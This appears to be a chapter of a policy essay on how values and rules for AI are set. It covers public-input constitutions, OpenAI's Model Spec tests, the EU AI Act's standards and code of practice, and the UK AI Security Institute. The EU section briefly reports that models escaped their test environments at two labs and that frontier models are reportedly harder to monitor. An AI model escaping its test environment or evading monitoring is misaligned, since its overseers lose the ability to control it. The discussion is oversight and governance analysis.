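*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that training a model on written rules makes its values easier for the public to understand and debate. That is true of the text of the rules, but the result also depends on their wording, the prompts, and the model that does the rating. Earlier experiments, summarized in *C3AI* (2025), found that a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control.

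OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people to read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the behaviour the company wants and leaves out training details, which vary with the kind of behaviour. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users can change. Any employee can propose an amendment, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

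The company also tests whether its models follow the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations that cover 225 clauses. Each conversation has a note on what counts as following the clause. An automated grader scores the model's answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so its narrow lead may partly reflect a bias towards answers like its own.

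### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, tried letting the public supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company did not track. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

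Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. In total, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

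The organizers counted a statement as irrelevant if training the chatbot on a principle could not make it behave as described, as with "The AI should report illegal activity". This was reasonable for a chatbot that could only write text, but the process had no step for explaining the problem to participants and asking what they wanted instead. Some models can now send emails, so whether they should report crimes has become a practical question.

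To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into groups that voted alike. This produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it, multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 83% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.57. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would pass. They chose 95 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's standard constitution, which they expected to make the training more likely to work, and acknowledged that there was no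 single correct cut-off.

Three researchers merged similar statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the finished text overlapped with those in the standard constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

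The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and race. People who chatted with both models rated them about equally helpful and the standard model slightly more harmless. The harmlessness gap was only just statistically significant, at 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means the standard model would win about 53% of comparisons.

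The experiment showed that a constitution from the public need not make a model worse. The team had no direct measure of whether the model followed that constitution. They also did not ask participants what to do when two principles conflict, and left such cases to the model.

Anthropic used little of the public's text in its products. In March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

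### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to gather public input on its models' behaviour. OODA Loop describes the team as an outgrowth of an earlier grant programme. OpenAI's largest study so far, *Collective alignment* (August 2025), reports about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

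Participants each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec, but OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to it. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

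The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the document, so it could change with a different model. OpenAI acknowledges this and gives the example of the Spec's instruction that models generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which a ranker could interpret in several ways.

OpenAI tried both an automated search and a researcher who read the responses to turn disagreements into amendments. The researcher noticed, as the automated search did not, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals internally and also considered safety policy and practical constraints. OpenAI was less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Spec.

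OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists some of the outcomes:

| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion aimed at a broad audience | Clearer permission | Clarified that the rule applies whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
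| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share wanted it allowed | Agreed in principle but postponed it for more research and safeguards |

OpenAI's refusal on tailored political content was probably right, because a participant who ranks four answers to one prompt cannot judge what would happen if a campaign sent millions of such messages. But OpenAI could have explained the danger to participants and asked them again. It also did not show them the final amendments, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

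OpenAI added the changes to the Model Spec in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list three more updates by August 2026, mostly about mental health, teenagers and false premises. The entries for these updates do not mention the public input process.

### Two ways to be impartial

"Be impartial" sounds like an instruction that almost anyone could support. The public's constitution in the Anthropic experiment contained a version of it, which told the model to be unbiased and objective "regardless of topic". Developers could turn it into either of two alignment requirements:

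| | Equal treatment | Following the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the rater | Choose the response that gives each side equal space and reaches no conclusion | Choose the response that states the best-supported conclusion, whichever side it favours |
| "Would a universal basic income help the US economy?" | Sets out both cases and stops | Says what trials of the policy found and how far those results apply |
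| "Are people warming the planet?" | Gives sceptics as much space as the climate panel | Says yes |
| What a tester counts as a failure | Any verdict | False balance |

No answer to the climate question can satisfy both meanings of impartiality. A person who votes for impartiality may have either one in mind, and no one can tell which from the vote.

Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on the public's constitution whether the moon landing was faked. It explained why the evidence shows that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But on survey questions about politics, the public's model declined to give an opinion more often than the standard model did. The researchers considered this consistent, since the moon landing question is about evidence and the political questions are mostly about opinion. Many political disputes involve both, however, and no participant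 voted on where to draw the line between them.

OpenAI's participants gave more detailed instructions, which made the conflict easier to see. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 of the study's prompts. For the question about universal basic income, participants on average approved of a criterion that the answer should present both sides and let the user decide. They also approved of one that it should weigh both sides and reach a conclusion, and another that it should stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming.

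The researchers also published a shorter list of at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which they selected using a language model and human reviewers. For this prompt, they kept the criterion that leaves the conclusion to the user and dropped the other two. Hitzig and colleagues say that the shorter list often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. They had earlier removed the criterion "be neutral and take a position on one side" as self-contradictory, although it was a fair summary of what participants had collectively asked for.

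After engineers settle the wording of the rules, they still have to decide which questions count as contested, which prompts to train on, and how strong the evidence must be before a model should state a conclusion. The last decision is a case of inductive risk. Someone also has to write the tester's notes and set the pass mark. At OpenAI, staff chose to make objectivity a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction.

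Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public define values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) tried a version of this for conversations about mental health: members of the public agreed on objectives, and specialists wrote rules to achieve them. This approach works best when people who agree on an objective would also agree on what counts as achieving it. People who agree that a model should be impartial often disagree about what impartiality looks like, so developers should show participants examples of how a model would behave under each interpretation and let them choose.

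### Forums where people talk first

Polis and the OpenAI study collected opinions from people who mostly worked alone, while Meta chose deliberative polling, a method that includes discussion. With Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, it held a forum on generative AI in October 2023 for 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In deliberative polling, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the subject in small groups and asks experts questions. Participants then answer the same questionnaire again, so organizers can see which opinions changed.

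Deliberative polling is better for telling people what engineers can't deliver, because experts can explain a constraint before the final vote. But a poll result such as "chatbots should tell people when they use past conversations" is still far from an instruction for training a model, and Meta's staff decided what to do with it. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, reports that the programme has since grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how to design AI.

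Public bodies have begun to hold their own public input exercises. The current efforts Rose names include a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah, and Engaged California, a programme run by California's government. These efforts are meant to inform public policy, so they can influence a model's written rules only if officials act on the results and companies respond.

Rose cites Taiwan as evidence that such methods rebuild trust. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister there, says new online tools and changes in how the government communicated raised public trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. The claim is hard to assess because Taiwan also elected a new government and handled the start of the pandemic well during those years.

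### Who can overrule the company

The most serious objection to public input exercises is that a company commissions them, picks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, warn that private governance can create "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make a company's actions look legitimate but do little for public values. They argue that choices between competing values should be made through democratic processes.

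The record so far partly supports the objection. Anthropic added one principle to its products' constitution, and OpenAI clarified some rules and declined or postponed the more controversial requests. There is no clear public example of participants' opposition leading either company to give up a rule it wanted to keep. OpenAI explained its refusals, but it had no legal duty to do so, unlike an EPA Administrator who overrules the agency's science advisers. Participants also had nowhere to appeal.

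These exercises lack the second principal that Guston's criteria require. The Collective Intelligence Project partnered with Anthropic, but the participants could not dismiss anyone, withhold money or demand a second vote. A company could end the exercise at any time.

Theorists of deliberative democracy would reply that advice can have value without binding anyone. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, argues that people who disagree about morality may still accept principles that came from a fair process. Anthropic's exercise met that standard only in part. It gave every participant an equal chance to speak and vote, but the decision that followed was private. The researchers did publish their data and methods, so critics can check how they got from the votes to the text.

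Rose suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from public input to public oversight. One precedent is Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel. Meta has agreed to follow the board's decisions on individual posts, but its wider policy recommendations are not binding. An AI company could similarly commit to adopting any amendment that passed a public vote unless it published a specific safety reason for refusing. This commitment would still depend on the company's continued consent, but it would make refusing harder.

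### Small samples and minorities

A random sample of 1,000 people is large enough to represent a country, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The margin for each group is larger when the sample is split among many groups. OpenAI's study had, on average, fewer than 40 people from each country outside the United States. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of about 16 points, and people who read English and sign up for surveys are not a random sample of Chile or Japan. Anthropic's sample was better for its purpose, but it can't be used to estimate what people outside the United States want.

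Combining the answers creates another problem. In Anthropic's process, a statement with 83% support could fail if the smaller group was lukewarm about it, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is not quite fair in describing the process as a kind of majority rule. But the method protects only groups that the software detects. The score multiplies the levels of support in each group. If a religious community makes up 5% of each of two groups and rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and passes easily. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five.

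Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, offers no perfect method. Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who wanted EPA to consider cost, proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The choice of method can therefore decide the result. Suppose 100 people rank three answers to the question about basic income:

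| | 60 people | 40 people | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear verdict | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| A balanced summary | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| A refusal to answer | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

The verdict wins a majority vote, but the balanced summary wins on average position. Hitzig and colleagues used average position to combine participants' rankings in a follow-up study. Neither result is a mistake, since the majority vote gives 60 people their first choice, while the average takes more account of the 40 people who dislike the verdict most.

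Social choice theorists do not dismiss public input because of this. Their work shows which conditions each method gives up, so organizers can choose a method openly before they see the votes. Organizers can also publish separate results for each group they know to be affected, such as disabled people, instead of relying on software to identify those groups. For some questions, giving users different settings would avoid the need for a single winner, and OpenAI says it may eventually define several sets of defaults. Different settings do not help when one person's setting can hurt somebody else, as with political manipulation.

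### Whether the model keeps to the rule

A rule with full public support is useful only if the model follows it in situations it wasn't trained for. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of its Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach something else, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

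Written principles can also leave a model without guidance when they conflict. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, an encyclopedia article, describes a 2025 experiment by researchers from Anthropic's fellows programme and the company Thinking Machines Lab. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between principles. Models disagreed strongly in over 70,000 of these, and often seemed to take "arbitrary positions" on the trade-off. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's participants had the chance to make this kind of choice.

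There is some evidence that training a model to behave well in some situations improves its behaviour in others. In 2026 OpenAI took a mostly ordinary training mix and added a small amount of material on beneficial traits, such as planning for what could go wrong. The model also improved on tests unlike the added material. This makes it more plausible that a general principle can affect behaviour beyond the training examples, but it doesn't establish that any particular principle from public input will.

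Better tests would help. The Guo and Wolfe suite has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, all simple everyday cases without attempts to trick the model. Its creators plan to add harder ones. Members of the public could also help by grading a sample of a trained model's answers, which would show whether the rule they approved produces the behaviour they intended.

### Thick alignment

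The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of the Biden administration, thinks the usual idea of alignment is too narrow. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, Nelson and Green (2026) distinguish "thin" from "thick" alignment. Thin alignment means getting reliable outputs from a given range of inputs. Thick alignment also requires developers to consider how people will use a system, with help from other disciplines and the public, both before and after release. Nelson adapted the term from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose "thick description" records both what people do and the context that gives it meaning.

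Nelson's main example is a chatbot that people use for therapy or companionship. It may pass its developer's tests and still contribute to a young person's self-harm, because the tests were not designed for that use. Any of the public exercises might also have missed this problem, because a participant who votes for "be friendly" or ranks answers to a single prompt is not thinking about a lonely teenager who talks to the chatbot for months.

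Nelson's model for doing better is the research programme on ethical, legal and social questions that accompanied the Human Genome Project. The programme did not prevent a Chinese scientist from editing the genes of human embryos, but Nelson says researchers had discussed the issue for so long that the international community almost immediately agreed that this was wrong. By contrast, people are still arguing about who or what is responsible for suicides linked to chatbots.

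The comparison supports early discussion more than any particular way of making decisions. Nelson presents the genome programme as a way to think about the problem, not an answer, and thick alignment does not specify who should choose between two versions of impartiality. Nelson considers regulation necessary but doubts that the United States will pass it. She therefore also appeals to companies' self-interest, arguing that people will not fully adopt products they distrust. Rose observes that Americans are growing more anxious about AI even as it becomes a bigger part of their daily lives, so this incentive may be weak.

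## The EU AI Act: from rights in law to technical standards

The European Union can make OpenAI and Anthropic change their rules, which the people who took part in the companies' exercises could not do. Its AI Act, which the elected European Parliament and ministers from the member states adopted in 2024, binds companies that offer AI there. The law protects health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, but it rarely specifies how much protection is enough. Companies have to look for that in technical standards and a code of practice, which other people write.

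The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). "High-risk" systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. General-purpose models include those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks recognized bodies to write these standards. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes their job as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. The two associations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission sent its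 request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and revised it in 2025.

Experts on the committee write a draft, and the national bodies collect comments and vote. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Companies may ignore the standard, but they then have to demonstrate compliance another way, with more work and less certainty.

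### Risk management, from the law to the draft

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to identify the risks, reduce them and ensure that any remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this. The table traces that phrase from the Act to the company.

| Text | Who wrote it | How much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
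| AI Act, 2024 | Parliament and member states | The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" |
| Request for standards, 2023 and 2025 | European Commission | No level; asks for a continuous process to prevent or minimize risks |
| Draft standard, May 2026 | JTC 21 | No level; providers must set objective criteria |
| Provider's own risk policy | The company | The level itself |

The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires objective criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The committee took this approach from the international standard for medical devices, which contains nearly the same sentence. But an independent certifier examines the manufacturer's work for riskier medical devices, whereas the AI Act lets most providers of systems on its high-risk list assess themselves.

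Suppose a program that screens job applications wrongly rejects 4% of qualified men and 6% of qualified women. With 10,000 qualified applicants of each sex, it turns away 400 men and 600 women. One provider sets the largest acceptable gap at one percentage point and has to fix the program. Another sets it at three points and can sell the same program unchanged. Both limits are objective because a tester can check them, and each provider could collect evidence to support its choice. Once the EU recognizes the standard, both providers could benefit from the presumption of conformity. A rejected woman could still sue under discrimination law, but she would first have to find out about the gap.

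One important improvement in CEN-CENELEC's draft is that it covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and excludes risks to the organization. Older, general standards for risk management help an organization protect its own objectives, so a company could treat a lawsuit as the harm and the discrimination as merely its cause.

The draft's method is still poorly suited to rights. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which works well for injuries. Under the EU's Charter, however, a limit on a right must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, and courts usually assess these conditions case by case. The draft's dedicated guidance on acceptable interference with rights is in an annex marked "informative", so providers do not have to follow it.

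### The delays

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, more than a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The committee missed the April deadline by a wide margin. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted an emergency measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if national bodies approve it at the comment stage. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. If a civil society group points out a serious flaw in a draft, companies might therefore use the flawed version before the committee addresses the problem.

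Lawmakers then postponed the deadlines. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and in August 2028 for other high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only gained time.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the quality management standard as adopted in July 2026 and legally recognized from 14 October. The risk management standard was still a draft that autumn. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body took public comments on it until 11 November and sold copies of the draft from €173.40.

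If standards are late or do too little for fundamental rights, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". A public institution can therefore take back the work, but it would then have to find the expertise and make the contested choices itself.

### Whether private committees should write the rules

Critics object that choices about fundamental rights belong to people voters can remove. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making under the proposed Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, later tried to identify the AI committee's members. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, it counted 143, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

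The group had to make its own count because there was no public list of participants. It also complained that there were no minutes of the meetings. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and pointed to the standards bodies' code of conduct. When the group formally requested the experts' affiliations, the responsible department replied that it held no documents showing them.

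The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. It relied on two rulings by the EU's highest court. In 2016 the court held that harmonized standards, which are written at the Commission's request, form part of EU law. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group concluded that work on AI standards should follow the same principles of openness as other lawmaking.

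The European Commission defended the system in a reply to the Ombudsman. The Commission decides what to request, receives progress reports every six months and reviews the result. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on the committee, and about a dozen examined all the drafts in February 2025. After the Commission recognizes a standard, Parliament or a member state can formally object to the recognition, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

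Legislators have good reason to delegate technical work. Few of them could write a test of data quality that suits both a medical scanner and a program that sorts loan applications, and a law that specified the test would soon be outdated. Standards bodies can bring in engineers who know where systems fail. The EPA's science advisers have a similar advantage over Congress, though a political appointee makes the final decision.

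The European Commission's controls are better at catching a missing legal requirement than a bad value judgement. In its reply, the Commission says that it is "not empowered to interfere" in a standard's technical content once the standard meets the procedural and legal requirements. It can't check whether a standard permits more risk than legislators wanted, because legislators never specified a level. But it also says it will assess whether each standard offers "a guaranteed level of protection". A standard that lets every provider choose its own level would probably need changes to pass that test.

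More seats for civil society would not solve this on their own, because the committee has mostly left companies to decide what risk is acceptable instead of imposing its own values. It would be better if Parliament or the Commission set limits for particular uses, such as the largest permitted gap in a hiring program's error rates, and the committee wrote the test. Where nobody can justify a number yet, a public body could at least review the companies' criteria and publish the range it will accept.

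The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced on 27 November. The Commission had already proposed a new law on standardization, as *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reported in October.

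### A code of practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have no harmonized standards yet, so the EU uses a voluntary code of practice. The Commission's AI Office organized the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the paper on risk thresholds for frontier AI. More than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others contributed, by the Commission's count. They commented on three drafts between November 2024 and spring 2025, and model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

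The code's longest chapter, on safety and security, applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning those with capabilities so advanced that they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

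The list of risks changed between drafts. The first draft named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of human control. In the third draft, the experts made it optional for companies to consider discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final text is a compromise that requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company judges whether its model poses any.

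The experts also cut the number of safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several others signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office how they do so.

### Who accepts the systemic risk

Under the code, a provider decides for itself what makes a systemic risk acceptable. For each risk, it normally defines a series of tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the current model has not reached. The provider explains how it uses the tiers, leaves a safety margin, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

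The code requires each company to set a threshold for acceptable risk but lets the company decide where to set it. Two careful companies could therefore follow the code and reach opposite decisions about the same model. One might refuse to release a model that helps a novice with any difficult step in making a dangerous virus, while another might refuse only if the model can guide a novice through the whole process. Both thresholds are measurable, and a model could reach the first without reaching the second.

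The EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice goes into more detail about responsibilities inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. The people responsible must have enough money, staff, information and computing power. These rules make it easier to find out after an accident who accepted a risk, but they don't give that person public authority to accept it.

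Starting with the companies' own criteria makes practical sense because developers know their models best and capabilities change faster than the EU can amend a law. The code also makes companies give the AI Office their reasoning, which they could keep private under a purely voluntary policy. The AI Office can challenge criteria that are plainly too weak.

But the public can set the acceptable level of risk itself, rather than leave it to industry, even when the measurements are uncertain. The US nuclear commissioners set their 0.1% goal despite similar uncertainty. Under the EU's system, the company first judges what risk is acceptable. The AI Office can overrule it, but has no published level of acceptable risk to cite. A company that wants to be stricter than its rivals has no assurance that they will face the same limit.

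### The scientific panel

The Act created a panel of independent experts to help the AI Office enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission selects up to 60 people for renewable two-year terms, based on expertise and independence from AI providers. Members must publish a declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must manage any conflicts of interest. These rules protect the panel from companies' influence better than from the Commission's, because the Commission chooses the members and decides whether to renew their terms.

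The panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert must name the provider's point of contact and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. After informing a board of member states' representatives, the AI Office can then demand information or evaluate the model, but the Act does not require it to do either.

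The panel does not appear to have issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes its work up to 23 November 2026 without mentioning one. The panel could still have issued one privately, since the Act doesn't require anyone to publish alerts. The members took office only in June, so they have had little time to investigate.

The panel's experts have already influenced enforcement less publicly. After a special meeting in October, they contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. The companies had to list all such incidents, say whether they affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).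 A formal question based on an expert's suggestion can be more useful than a public warning, because a company can be fined for a misleading answer. But outsiders cannot tell which questions came from the panel, or whether the AI Office rejected others.

### What the AI Office can enforce

Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Acting mainly through the AI Office, it can now:

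- demand documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code;
- require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk;
- restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. They also have far more people than the AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned EU leaders that the most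 demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example by checking evaluation results and the computing power used in training.

The first major test may come soon. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over the escapes. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

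The companies may have a legal defence. The Act does not generally apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code supports this view, because its signatories, including both companies, promise to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the law. If the companies' defence succeeds, the EU will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer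 puts it on the market.

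## The UK AI Security Institute: expert testing without regulatory power

The EU can fine an AI company, but it may have little power over a model that hasn't been released. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, tests many leading models before their release, but it can't demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a launch. Its influence depends on companies agreeing to the tests and on ministers acting on the results.

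### A laboratory inside government

The institute began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. The government had already announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The institute's founding document stated that it was not a regulator and that its evaluations would not certify any system as safe.

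The institute says it tests models, advises the UK and allied governments, and has given more than £15 million in research grants. It calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, far more than the EU AI Office's evaluation unit.

Many staff came from AI companies and universities. Jade Leung, who once led a governance team at OpenAI, was the institute's chief technology officer while advising the Prime Minister on AI. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

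These connections help test results reach the Prime Minister quickly, but they leave the institute without the double accountability in Guston's definition of a boundary organization. The institute is part of a government department, so ministers can rename it, move it or close it without a vote in Parliament. Nobody on the scientific side has comparable power. Outside scientists can check some of its work, because it publishes research and gives away its testing software, but they can't dismiss its directors or withhold its funding.

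Parliament has also found the institute hard to question. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee responsible for business and science, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was not how public institutions were expected to treat Parliament. The institute gave evidence on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four AI companies had done so.

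### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the organization the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. For the 2023 summit, however, the government had defined AI safety more broadly. As Rough notes, that definition covered preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate.

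There is a good case for the narrower focus. Unlike a university, a government team can use secret intelligence about weapons and hackers, while outside researchers can study bias in a hiring program without security clearance. But deciding which harms the government's best testers should study is a value judgement, and a minister made that decision by announcement.

Someone still has to deal with the harms that the institute set aside. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) described the law on AI as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the others, so people can suffer discrimination or lose their privacy without means of redress.

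### How voluntary access works

At Bletchley Park, leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, but *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of the big developers had not yet given the institute access to do so. At a summit in Seoul the following month, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In February 2025 the government told Parliament that it would bring in "highly targeted legislation" to build on these commitments and strengthen the institute's role, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 3rd February 2025* (2025). By November 2026 the UK still had no law specifically for frontier AI safety.

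A typical test of an unreleased model goes roughly like this:

- The company and the institute agree which version of the model the testers will see, for how long, and what must stay confidential.
- Testers give the model sets of tasks, such as hacking exercises or questions about laboratory work, and compare its results with those of earlier models and human experts.
- Specialists try to defeat the safeguards that should make it refuse dangerous requests.
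- The institute sends its findings to the developer and can brief ministers.
- The developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model.

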